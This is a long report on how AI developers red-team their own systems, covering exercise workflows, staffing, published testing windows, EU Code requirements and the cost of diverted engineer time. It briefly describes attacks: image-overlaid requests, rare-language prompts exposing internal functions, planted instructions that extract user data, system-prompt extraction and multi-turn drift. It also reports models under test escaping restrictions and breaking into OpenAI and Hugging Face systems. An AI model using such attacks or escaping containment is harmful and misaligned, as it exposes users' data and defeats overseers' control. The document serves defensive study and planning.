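# Internal Red-Teaming by a Developer's Own Engineers: Staff Time, Inside Knowledge and Blind Spots

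## What internal red-teaming is and how an exercise runs

In internal red-teaming, people who work for the company that builds a system test it by trying to make it misbehave. They act as an attacker or a frustrated ordinary user and try to get the system to, for example, explain how to commit a crime or leak private data. They then report their findings, which are faults that other people can reproduce and judge. An insider is any tester on the developer's payroll, including staff who never worked on the system being tested, and an outsider is any other tester.

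The name "red-teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security, using teams to attack classified systems, and AI developers borrowed it from computer security. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice lost something, because it began as a way to question a plan before anyone acted on it, while AI companies mostly attack things they have already built. This fits the exercises below, nearly all of which start from a working model or product.

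### Benchmarks, quality tests and outside testers

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, which makes models easy to compare, but it can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, based on their work at Microsoft, that red-teaming takes far more human effort but can find kinds of harm that no dataset covers yet. In one operation, the testers got a language model to accept a scammer's goals, then connected it to speech software so that it could speak with a victim. At Microsoft, teams separate from the red team run the standard safety benchmarks.

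When a red team finds a bad output, it shows that the output is possible but very little about how often users will encounter it. In its guide *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, Microsoft warns against treating individual examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is. It advises probing by hand first, then using the findings to decide what to measure.

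Ordinary quality testing checks whether a product does its job. *AI Red Teaming*, from the business-software company Salesforce, describes a quick "smoke test" of this sort that clears away obvious defects before anyone spends time on deeper attacks. Red-teaming looks for ways the product can fail, including failures that involve no malice. Bullwinkel and colleagues also play harmless users who stumble into trouble, including people in emotional distress, and they think a harmful answer to such a user is probably worse than the same answer extracted by a trick.

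External red-teaming differs from internal red-teaming only in who employs the tester, which doesn't determine the tester's system access, system knowledge or subject expertise. System access is what a tester can open or run, such as the code, the logs, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a version of the model without its safeguards. System knowledge is what a tester knows about how the developer built, trained and connected the system. Subject expertise is knowledge of the field in which harm could occur, such as medicine or biology. A physician on a short contract may have a great deal of expertise and no system knowledge, while an accountant on the developer's staff who joins a company hackathon has little of any of the three.

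### Three ways to staff it

Microsoft's AI Red Team is the best-documented example of a dedicated red team, a group of employees whose regular job is to attack the company's systems. It grew out of the company's older security red teams, and Microsoft officially established it in 2018. At first it looked for conventional security holes and for inputs that would evade a classifier. Chatbots and the products built around them then greatly increased its workload. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024.

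The pace has risen since. The news site DIGIT reported 67 operations for 2024, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) puts the figure for 2025 at more than 100, half as many again as the year before. (The 67 sit oddly beside the earlier total of 80-odd. Either the team did most of its work since 2021 in a single year, or the two counts define an operation differently.)

Even at that pace, one team cannot test everything a company of this size ships. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), models and products that the company designates as high risk go to the AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams. The people developing the rest generally attack their own work, and a launch review checks what they did. According to the 2026 report, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before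 release between July 2025 and June 2026. An operation can cover several products, and some of those releases were surely minor, but most of the probing must still fall to people whose main job is building.

Borrowed engineers are employees who leave other work for a limited time to take part in an exercise. An exercise can also borrow people from across a whole company. Before it released Bing Chat in February 2023, Microsoft brought together dozens of security and responsible-AI experts from different parts of the business to look for new kinds of risk. Other staff had already red-teamed the underlying GPT-4 model.

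Salesforce has tried a third form, an exercise open to all employees. The company's account, *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety*, describes a hackathon in which more than 100 employees attacked its xGen chat model over several weeks, some in Palo Alto and others remotely. The ethics, AI research and offensive security teams organised it, recruiting through internal chat channels and offering prizes, with a live leaderboard. All four prizes for the most successful attacks went to an AI researcher and three people in security jobs, which suggests that opening an exercise to everyone does not by itself spread the skill beyond specialists. The prizes for the most interesting attack went to another AI researcher, a policy manager and a communications lead. Many of the strangest attacks came from employees who chose to stay anonymous.

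Companies mix these forms. Salesforce's staff profile *Ben Risher* describes a small dedicated team called ExploitAI, whose leader, Risher, was also one of the hackathon's ten core organisers. Google has two dedicated teams. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) explains that the AI Red Team brings specialist knowledge of models, and that the traditional red team can help it when an attack first requires access to an internal system. They work together because a real intruder would use whichever route was easier, regardless of which department was responsible for it.

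### When a developer chooses insiders

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists timing, subject expertise and the sensitivity of intellectual property as OpenAI's considerations when choosing between internal and external testers. Internal testers are useful at the start because they can try a system early and tell later testers where to look. OpenAI's own staff generally make the first decisions about what to test, since they see the early evaluation results first and know the details of the model's development. Internal testers are also the better choice where legal or property concerns make it impractical to give anyone else access.

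The need for expertise mostly favours outside testers. OpenAI brought in scientists to judge how well its o1 models could plan biology experiments, and it looks outside for knowledge of law, medicine or regional politics. Ahmad and colleagues add that independent testers also reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. Their paper is about external testing and covers internal teams in only a few sentences, so these are a practitioner's rules of thumb rather than findings from a comparison. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026), Microsoft also announced a network of outside specialists, saying that no single internal team could cover every language and field.

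### An exercise from start to finish

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle that Microsoft used on Phi-3, a family of small language models it released in 2024. One group attacked the model, another trained it further to fix the weaknesses, and then they repeated the process. The paper lists 12 contributors from the team that built the model, 17 from the AI Red Team and two from the Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's policy on harmful content.

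The work starts with choosing which harms to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the damage that could happen in the real world and working back to the attacks that might cause it. The choice depends on what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, a small model that cannot read an encoding such as base64 will not follow malicious instructions hidden in it, so testing for that wastes effort. A model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model helping with short stories. The red team agrees the categories of harmful content with the Office of Responsible AI. For Phi-3, the testing covered 15 categories.

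Google's testers instead start by defining an attacker with certain abilities and a certain goal, then work out the steps this attacker would take. The two approaches should often lead to the same attacks, but starting from an attacker leaves less room to consider users who mean no harm.

The next step is to prepare the access and tools. The product or model team is best placed to supply the version to test, and which version it supplies affects what the testers can find. Testing a model without safeguards shows the underlying risk, while testing a finished product shows what users will encounter. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a model without safeguards may need separate engineering work to run, and that later training can make the results obsolete. Microsoft recommends testing both the base model and the application, with and without safeguards, and giving each tester written instructions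 that cover the purpose, the assigned harms, the time to spend and how to record results. For Phi-3, according to *PyRIT* (2024), the red team itself prepared datasets with hundreds of prompts and prompt-image pairs. PyRIT, the team's own software, sends such prompts in bulk and scores the replies.

Small details of the tools matter. In earlier Salesforce exercises, testers copied each prompt into a spreadsheet by hand and disliked it. For the hackathon, the organisers built an interface that logged every prompt and reply automatically and let testers rewrite the model's standing instructions.

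Google adds rules of engagement at this stage. Its testers may attack only systems that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages, and they may not bribe or threaten anyone. They never access real customer data, so they create artificial accounts to attack. They also keep a detailed log, which lets the defenders tell an exercise from a real intrusion and later check what they failed to notice.

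The testers then start probing. Microsoft suggests an open-ended first round, in which they follow their curiosity and record whatever looks wrong. The organisers use those records to draw up a list of harms, with definitions and examples, which testers work through in later rounds. Successful attacks are often simple. One model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested usually refused a request for illegal content when they typed it, but often complied when they laid the same words over a picture.

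Other attacks chain several weaknesses. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Some findings have little to do with AI. In a video-processing service, the team found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video library, which could have let an attacker reach internal resources with a doctored file.

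The raw results go to triage, where staff check, rank and assign the findings. This is fairly routine for a conventional security hole, because the fault is usually easy to reproduce and its severity easy to rate. Harmful answers from a language model are harder to triage. The same prompt may produce one once in two tries or once in a thousand, nobody can say exactly why the prompt worked, and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful. When the Microsoft team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. The red team has sometimes needed subject experts to rate answers in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons-related science. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI add that some findings fall under no existing policy, so staff must decide whether to write a new one or change how the model should behave.

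An exercise can also stall at triage. The Salesforce organisers collected thousands of prompts and replies, which they sorted by type of harm using both human reading and automatic scoring. One of their main lessons was to have that sorting process ready beforehand, because a model in training changes quickly and a late finding may describe a version that no longer exists. They gave the model's developers organised data showing where the model was weakest. Microsoft recommends sending the other people concerned a shorter, regular report with the top issues, a link to the raw data and the plan for the next round.

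Other teams fix the problems that the red team finds. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the AI Red Team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to address them. In the FFmpeg case, the service's engineers updated the library and isolated it from the network. For Phi-3, the model team assembled new training data and trained the model on it with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. This split keeps the testers from having to defend their own repairs, but it makes them depend on another team's priorities. Majumdar and colleagues argue that a company must track, rank and fix each issue and then verify the fix, and that red-teaming is performative without this process.

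After a repair, the system has to be retested for new faults as well as old ones, because the repair can cause problems of its own. While preparing its MAI-Image-1 picture generator, Microsoft made a filter stricter to protect children and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. With Phi-3, the red team and the model team went through several rounds, and harmful output fell in every category. The size of the drop should be read with caution because the red team had written its prompts to provoke harmful answers, which inflates the percentages. The same team's findings had also guided the training, so some of the improvement may reflect a model fitted to that team's tests. The same caution applies to the 90% reduction in problematic outputs that Cha, Lugo and Tan report in *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products* for a Salesforce coding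 tool, after an employee bug bounty (a contest with a cash prize for the best reported fault) and several rounds of follow-up testing.

The cycle stops when the product ships, usually with some risk remaining. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a later model in the same family, reports that a two-week exercise found several risky behaviours, that further training addressed them, and that more red-teaming was needed across a broader range of harms. Developers can reuse the prompts after the exercise. Salesforce used the prompts from its hackathon to train several xGen models and to improve a detector for malicious instructions. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the prompts that red-teamers had written for its image generator, DALL-E 3, used it to generate many more of the same kind, and turned the enlarged set into an automatic test.

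## How much staff time it takes: the published figures

A company planning its own red-teaming has few published figures from which to estimate the hours. Developers usually report the people, products or weeks involved. The obvious place for a total in hours would be a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and testing. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected what system cards and related reports disclose about testing time for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind models released between March 2023 and April 2026. The passages give durations for outside testers and in one case a headcount, but no total for the hours that a company's own engineers worked. This doesn't prove that no such total exists, because miclchen was looking for outsiders' access times. (Claude Opus 4.6 did the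 initial research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may also be wrong.)

Durations for internal work are easier to find. Microsoft's exercise on Phi-4 took two weeks, and Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos Preview took 24 hours. Calculating staff hours from either figure also requires knowing how many people took part and how much of their day they spent on it.

### Days, people and hours

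The basic calculation is simple:

person-hours = people × working days × hours per person per day

Published accounts usually give only one or two of the three numbers, and the missing ones can greatly change the total. According to the GPT-5 system card, as quoted by miclchen, Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks attacking successive versions of the model, with more than 70 experts. The team is external to OpenAI but belongs to its largest investor. The exercise took 8,400 hours if 70 people worked eight-hour days for three weeks, but only 280 if each worked a single four-hour afternoon.

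Even a figure in hours can be ambiguous. An article on the blog amamreza786 (2025), apparently a repost from a news site, reports that 16 security researchers with PhDs had 40 hours to test ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. They found seven exploits. The total was 640 hours if each researcher had 40, but if they shared the 40 hours, they averaged two and a half each. The article describes the testers as employed by the company, which could mean staff or contractors.

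Exercises with the same number of person-hours can also be very different. One person working for 20 days and 20 people working for one day both put in 160 hours. The 20 people will have more ideas, but they will also repeat each other's work, and none of them has time to use one week's results to design a new attack the next week. Some steps have to happen in order, however many people are available. Testers cannot retest a repair until somebody has made it.

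Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version of the model on January 24, 2026 and a second on January 26, and Anthropic launched the model on February 5. Apollo expected that developing the right experiments would take significant time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Extra staff might have helped a little, but somebody still had to design the experiments, get them working and interpret the results.

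Calendar time can also overstate the labour. During a three-week exercise, testers wait for access, long test runs and repairs by other teams, and they may do other work in the meantime. According to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had one week with the model, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

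The European Union has a more specific standard for staffing and time in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Code (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies choose whether to sign it, and following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the law. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

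Appendix 3.4 of that chapter covers the people and resources for a model evaluation. It applies to the full assessment a company carries out before putting a model on the market, but not to the lighter, often automated checks it runs during development. These evaluations include much besides red-teaming, but the Code also requires companies to check that their safeguards hold up under attack, for instance against jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get round a model's refusals.

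The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The appendix lists three kinds of background as indications that someone is qualified:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed or developed an evaluation method for that risk which is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
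- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

This limits which employees a company can borrow for the work. A security engineer with three years' experience would qualify to test a model's hacking abilities, but most of the staff who might join a company-wide hackathon would not. So the hours have to come from a fairly small group of specialists, who probably have plenty of other work.

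The company must also give the team adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The testers should receive relevant information such as the model's standing instructions, training data and earlier test results. They need enough computing power to run long tests, run several at once and repeat them. The appendix separately requires "adequate staffing" and adequate engineering support. The supporting engineers, among other things, inspect the results for software bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is, and a count of the testers alone would leave out this staff time.

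The standard is that the team should have enough time to design or adapt an evaluation, debug it, run it and analyse the results competently. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, though a newer method may need longer. miclchen also cites AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, which gives the same figure as often necessary for substantially novel systems.

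Twenty business days is four working weeks, but the Code sets no minimum number of people. One full-time tester would work 160 hours in that period, and five would work 800. The Code names four systemic risks that every company must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a company gave each risk a team of three for 20 full days, the testers would work 1,920 hours, not counting engineering support. Those hours would take four weeks if all four teams worked at once, or 16 weeks if they worked one after another.

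### How long outside testers get

Appendix 3.5 applies the same 20-day standard to outside evaluators, whose testing windows are much better documented than those of internal teams. The table gives examples from miclchen's list. METR is an independent group that tests, among other things, how well models can act on their own. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and SecureBio tests for biological risks.

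| Model and release date | Outside tester | Published window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers recruited by OpenAI | About 2.5 months before launch |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks, depending on the source |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
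| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Most of these windows are far shorter than the Code's example of 20 business days. METR first received GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, four weeks before release, which is apparently the longest documented access period among recent models. Its work took three weeks, or about 15 business days. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the Code's example. This comparison cannot establish whether any company broke the Code, because several of the windows predate it, the 20 days are an example rather than a fixed minimum, and some models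 qualify for exemptions. The list also includes only evaluations with a published length, so it may not be representative.

These windows are only indirect evidence of how much work the developer's own staff did. Insiders can start months earlier, on unfinished versions, and continue after outsiders have lost access. They usually have more to cover, since METR was examining a few specific abilities while the developer has to consider everything from privacy to weapons. Outsiders also depend on the launch schedule and on when the company gives them access. Anthropic described its arrangement with outside testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice", but that doesn't show how long its own engineers had been testing.

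A short testing period for outsiders gives some reason to suspect that internal testing of the final version was also short. If a model's last round of training ends a week before launch, even its developers have at most a week to test the finished model before launch. But they may have tested nearly identical versions for much longer, and the published dates rarely show whether they did.

Outside testing also uses some of the developer's staff time, because somebody has to prepare the model, set up access and answer questions. Giving outside testers more time can therefore mean more work for the developer's staff, even though none of that work would count as internal red-teaming.

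### Reports of shorter testing at OpenAI

There is little direct evidence of how long developers give their own staff to test a model, and some of it comes from press reports. In July 2024 the Washington Post, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, described how OpenAI tested GPT-4o before its launch that May. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. The testers compressed the evaluations into one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before this testing began.

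OpenAI disputed some of this account, but not that the tests took a week. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" and acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that a week had been enough but that the timing had been "squeezed", and that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI had planned to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming, and it promised to allow more time in future.

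That one week was only part of the staff time involved. According to the same representative, the team started dry runs a few weeks before the launch so that it could begin testing as soon as the model was ready. It also booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the company's safety advisers that they would have limited time to analyse the results. The length of outside testing can also be a poor guide to the length of inside testing. Outside red-teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before launch, while OpenAI's own staff had a week for one of its most important sets of tests.

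In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing times had shrunk much further. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) summarises claims by eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, that they now had "just days" for evaluations that had previously taken several months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares six months for GPT-4 with days for o3. The people involved also complained that the work was less thorough and that they lacked resources. One criticism was that OpenAI had run some of its most labour-intensive misuse tests, which require custom datasets and further training of the model, only on older and less capable models.

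OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also responded to a complaint that testers were examining unfinished versions, saying these were nearly identical to the final models.

The figure for GPT-4 fits the public record, since OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. The figure for o3 fits less well, because METR had at least 15 days with that model. "Days" may therefore describe particular tests or testers rather than the whole process. The reply about automation is plausible, because software can shorten a test without making it less thorough. A larger team could also do the same number of hours in less time. But the sources said that resources had fallen along with time, which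 would mean fewer hours as well as fewer days, and neither side gave the numbers needed to check.

The figures published since then show no clear trend. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. None of these figures show whether OpenAI's own testers got the extra time the company promised in 2024.

OpenAI was more open about the demands on its engineers after an accident in July 2026. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models being tested for hacking ability escaped the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. It used the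 time to strengthen and red-team its research environments, and it moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI wrote that this took "substantial engineering effort, at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Developers rarely say publicly that such work displaced other engineering, but the statement includes no headcount or hours. The effort was also an emergency response that combined red-teaming with repairs, new monitoring and changes to training, so even a precise total would be a poor guide to the staff time needed for a routine exercise.

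### Four engineers for a week each quarter

Kulkarni's *Red-Teaming Our Own AI* gives an actual figure for diverted staff time at a much smaller company, where a team builds a document-processing system for businesses. Every quarter, four engineers stop working on new features for one week and try to break the system. This is one engineering lead's anecdote, unsupported by time sheets, and nothing shows that the arrangement is typical.

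If four engineers each spend one 40-hour week per quarter, that is 160 hours a quarter, or 640 hours a year. The total staff time is probably much higher. Kulkarni describes the whole cycle, which also includes planning the attacks, documenting the results and fixing what matters, as "several weeks of work per quarter". If that meant three weeks for each of the four engineers, the annual total would be 1,920 hours. The team also does lighter testing between the quarterly cycles.

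Repairs can take longer than the attacks that lead to them. The engineers found that their safety filters worked well in English but caught only about 80% of the same attacks in Hindi and 60% in Marathi. They had to rebuild part of the filter system, which took two sprints (short planning periods, often of two weeks each). A company that budgets staff time only for the attack week could easily have nobody free to fix the serious faults it finds.

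Kulkarni's account also shows why more hours do not produce proportionally more findings. In the first cycle, three of the four engineers independently extracted the system's hidden instructions within the first hour, so two of them repeated a discovery. Kulkarni had started the programme after one engineer took about 40 minutes to get the system to produce fabricated compliance data. By then the system had passed several kinds of testing and an outside security audit, and had been in use for three months. Another attack worked by gradually changing the model's behaviour over 15 to 20 turns of conversation, which is harder to discover in a quick session.

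Kulkarni suggests that teams new to internal red-teaming start with two engineers for three days (48 hours of testing in total), using a standard list of common security risks, and do slightly more the next quarter. Kulkarni reports that other engineering leads usually object that they are too busy shipping features.

### Security staffing in ordinary software

Ordinary software security has better staffing data, from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a regular study of how companies organise this work. The latest edition, BSIMM16, covers 111 organisations with 223,700 developers, according to an announcement by its publisher, the security company Black Duck (2026). The announcement gives no ratio of security staff to developers, but an earlier edition does.

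Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) covers 130 firms, each with a central group responsible for software security. The median firm had 1.38 full-time members of this group for every 100 developers. The average was 3.87 because a few firms had very large groups for their size, and it falls to 2.09 without the top ten. The median was 0.69 per 100 at firms with at least 700 developers and 2.33 at smaller firms. A company with 1,000 developers would have about seven people in its security group at the large-firm median.

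Many firms also have "security champions", who are developers, testers and other staff who help with security while keeping their usual jobs. They are like borrowed engineers, except that the role is continuous. The 130 firms had about 7,500 champions and 3,600 members of security groups, although 50 of the firms had no champions. The report doesn't estimate how many hours these people contribute.

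These ratios are only loosely comparable to AI red-teaming. Firms choose to take part in BSIMM, so they probably take security more seriously than most. Their security groups also set policy, train developers, review designs and help respond to incidents, so they spend only part of their time attacking software. Kulkarni's 640 hours a year is about a third of a full-time job. A company with 100 developers and the median ratio would have 1.4 full-time security staff, who would have to spend about a quarter of their time on attacks to reach 640 hours.

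## Estimating the cost of diverted engineering time

Kulkarni's 640 hours a year are the hours that four engineers spend attacking their own product. The company gives up more than that, because somebody also has to prepare the exercise, sort the findings and retest the repairs, and engineers lose time when they leave their usual work and come back to it. Against this, some testing would have happened without any exercise. A fuller count looks like this:

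diverted hours = preparation + probing + triage + retesting + switching − testing that would have happened anyway

The cost of the exercise follows from the hours:

cost = diverted hours × value of an hour + computing + cost of any delay to the release

Computing costs cover the machine time for running the model under attack. They are low when people type their attacks by hand but can be much higher when software generates them.

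### Which hours count

It is easy to forget to subtract the time engineers would have spent on similar work anyway. The *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (2026), from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), includes the same subtraction in its method for estimating what a new rule will cost businesses. Its example is a rule that every airport must have a perimeter fence, which may add no cost if airports normally build fences anyway. Similarly, if the exercise replaces 100 hours that engineers would have spent checking a product by hand before launch, those hours are not a cost of the exercise.

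A dedicated red team attacks products as its ordinary work, so the company pays for its hours but doesn't take anyone away from building. However, if the team spends a month testing one product, it can't use that time to test another.

It is also easy to count the same hour twice. Suppose an engineer joins an exercise full-time for two weeks, and colleagues keep calling with questions about their regular work. The calls leave less time for probing, but the engineer is still away for only 80 hours. The switching hours in the formula should therefore cover only time lost from other work: handing tasks over beforehand, picking them up again afterwards, and any extra time colleagues need to cover the gap.

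Repair time belongs on a separate line from the time spent on the exercise. If the red team didn't find a fault, a customer or an attacker might find it later, and engineers would have to repair it then. In those cases, the exercise only brings the work forward. Charging repairs to the exercise would also make a red team that found ten serious faults look more expensive than one that found nothing. Some faults would never have come to light before the company replaced the product, and for those the exercise does add repair hours. Managers still need to see the repair hours, since they have to fit them into the current schedule.

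The same reasoning applies to a late release. The delay is due to the exercise if the company postpones the launch because the testers haven't finished, and due to the fault if it postpones because they found something dangerous.

### What an hour is worth

Analysts usually value an hour of staff time at what the employer pays for it. *Valuing Time in U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Baxter, Robinson and Hammitt, 2017) explains why. The true cost of an hour is the value of its best alternative use, which is hard to observe. But employers will only pay for labour if they expect the work to be worth at least as much as it costs, so the cost of employing someone is a reasonable estimate of the value of what that person would otherwise have produced. That cost includes pre-tax wages, benefits such as health insurance and pensions, and a share of indirect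 costs such as office space and personnel administration.

Indirect costs and benefits can add a lot to the cost of wages. To cover them, PM&C multiplies its default wage for an average Australian employee, A$52.31 an hour, by 1.75, giving about A$91.50.

This price is about right if the company can hire as many engineers as it wants. Suppose they cost $150 an hour, including overheads. The company will keep hiring until another hour of engineering no longer brings in more than $150, so losing an hour costs it about $150. But if suitable engineers are scarce and an hour of their work brings in $400, the company can't find more to hire at $150. Each diverted hour then costs it $400, even though the payroll records still show $150.

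AI developers are probably closer to the second case for the people they most need. Few people meet the EU Code of Practice's standard for evaluators, and a company cannot hire many of them in time for next month's launch. Salary plus overheads is therefore best treated as a minimum estimate of what their time costs. PM&C's figure is also a poor guide here because its method deliberately excludes opportunity costs other than those caused by delay. This simplification is sensible for a rule affecting thousands of ordinary businesses, but much less so for a laboratory reassigning its scarcest staff.

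The estimate can also be too high. An engineer who is waiting for a long training run to finish gives up very little work by joining an exercise, and a manager with some notice can postpone the least useful tasks.

Unpaid time has to be valued differently. Salaried engineers may well do some of their attacking in the evening, especially in a contest with prizes. The employer loses no working hours and so will record no cost for this time, but the engineers give up their leisure. Baxter and colleagues suggest valuing such time at the after-tax wage, on the theory that people compare an hour off with the take-home pay for an hour of work. A company that wants to know an exercise's cost to its staff as well as its budget should include this time.

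### When testing delays a release

Delay has its own line in the formula because its cost has little to do with how many people are testing. In PM&C's example, a business waits six months for permission to sell a product. If it could have started selling on the first day, it loses six months of sales. If it would not have been ready for the first four months, it loses only two. A three-week exercise may similarly delay a release by three weeks, by a day or not at all, depending on what else has to happen before launch.

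The cost of a day's delay is also easy to exaggerate. If a customer buys a subscription on Thursday instead of Monday, the company loses only a few days of payments. The right figure is the income the company never recovers, minus any costs it avoids by launching later. This may be close to zero for a minor feature, but it could be very large for a major model when a competitor is about to launch.

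### Time lost in switching tasks

The hours lost to switching between tasks are the hardest to estimate. A borrowed engineer leaves work half-finished for two weeks, then has to remember how it fitted together. Researchers have mostly studied much shorter interruptions, lasting minutes or hours.

*The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008) describes field observations of 36 people, timed to the second over about three days each. They returned to 82% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and worked on about two other things in the meantime. People often quote the 23 minutes as the time it takes to regain concentration after an interruption, but it is the time away from the interrupted task. Multiplying it by the number of interruptions would count the other work as a loss. The people in the study did complain that getting back into a task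 was hard, but the figure doesn't measure that difficulty.

Computer logs give a closer estimate of the time lost to interruptions. Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* examined about 10,000 programming sessions by 85 programmers, where a new session began after a break of at least 15 minutes. The time from the start of a session to the first change in the code was under a minute in only 10% of sessions, and over half an hour in about 30%. When programmers went back to the exact code they had last edited, they made a change within a minute 35% of the time.

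Some of that half-hour is ordinary work, however. The programmer may be hunting for a bug, which Parnin and Rugaber think explains many of the longest gaps, and the logs don't record why the programmer had stopped. Most of the data is also from 2005, long before developers had AI coding tools. Even if the whole half-hour were lost, six engineers who each had one slow start on joining an exercise and another on leaving it would lose only six hours in total. Engineers presumably lose more time after a two-week absence than after a 15-minute break, but these logs can't be used to estimate how much more.

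*Multitasking Across Industry Projects* (Kohl, Vasilescu and Prikladnicki, 2020) found that switches of less than three minutes did not affect the results of developers in industry, but returning became harder as the interruption grew longer and the developer had more context to recover. It repeated an earlier study of developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, *The Sky Is Not the Limit* (Vasilescu, Blincoe and colleagues), which linked frequent switching between projects within a day to lower productivity, although people who worked on several projects produced more overall. If the same holds for red-teaming, borrowing an engineer for two full weeks should reduce their productivity less than borrowing them for two hours a day over eight weeks, even though both take 80 hours.

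*Impact of task switching and work interruptions on software development processes*, a 2017 study by Tregubov and colleagues, found that developers with two or more projects spent an average of 17% of their effort on interruptions from one project to another. This was less than a rule of thumb by the software writer Gerald Weinberg had predicted. Wilson (2021), whose review includes the study's abstract, decided to drop the rule from his lectures. The developers worked in an educational setting and kept their own logs. The 17% doesn't transfer directly to borrowed engineers, because the developers worked on several projects at the same time, whereas a borrowed engineer leaves one job for another and then returns.

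*The Cost of Interrupted Work*, by Mark, Gudith and Klocke, even found that interruptions made people faster. Its 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a personnel manager answering batches of emails, and a supposed supervisor interrupted some batches with questions. Excluding the interruptions themselves, people took about 20.5 minutes for an interrupted batch and 22.8 for an uninterrupted one. When interrupted, they made no more errors, but they wrote somewhat less and reported more stress, which rose from about 7 to over 9 on a 20-point scale. People can evidently make up lost time by hurrying, at least for 20 minutes and with simple emails that require little memory of earlier work.

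Interruptions are harder to recover from in programming. In *Breaking the Flow*, Ma, Huang and Leach interrupted 20 university students during programming tasks and found that the effect depended on the task and the type of interruption. On-screen requests from someone in authority slowed the students down when they were trying to understand code. In code review, the effect varied with the combination of on-screen and in-person interruptions. An engineer returning after two weeks has to understand a lot of code again, so this result is more relevant than the one about emails, but the sample was small and the interruptions were brief.

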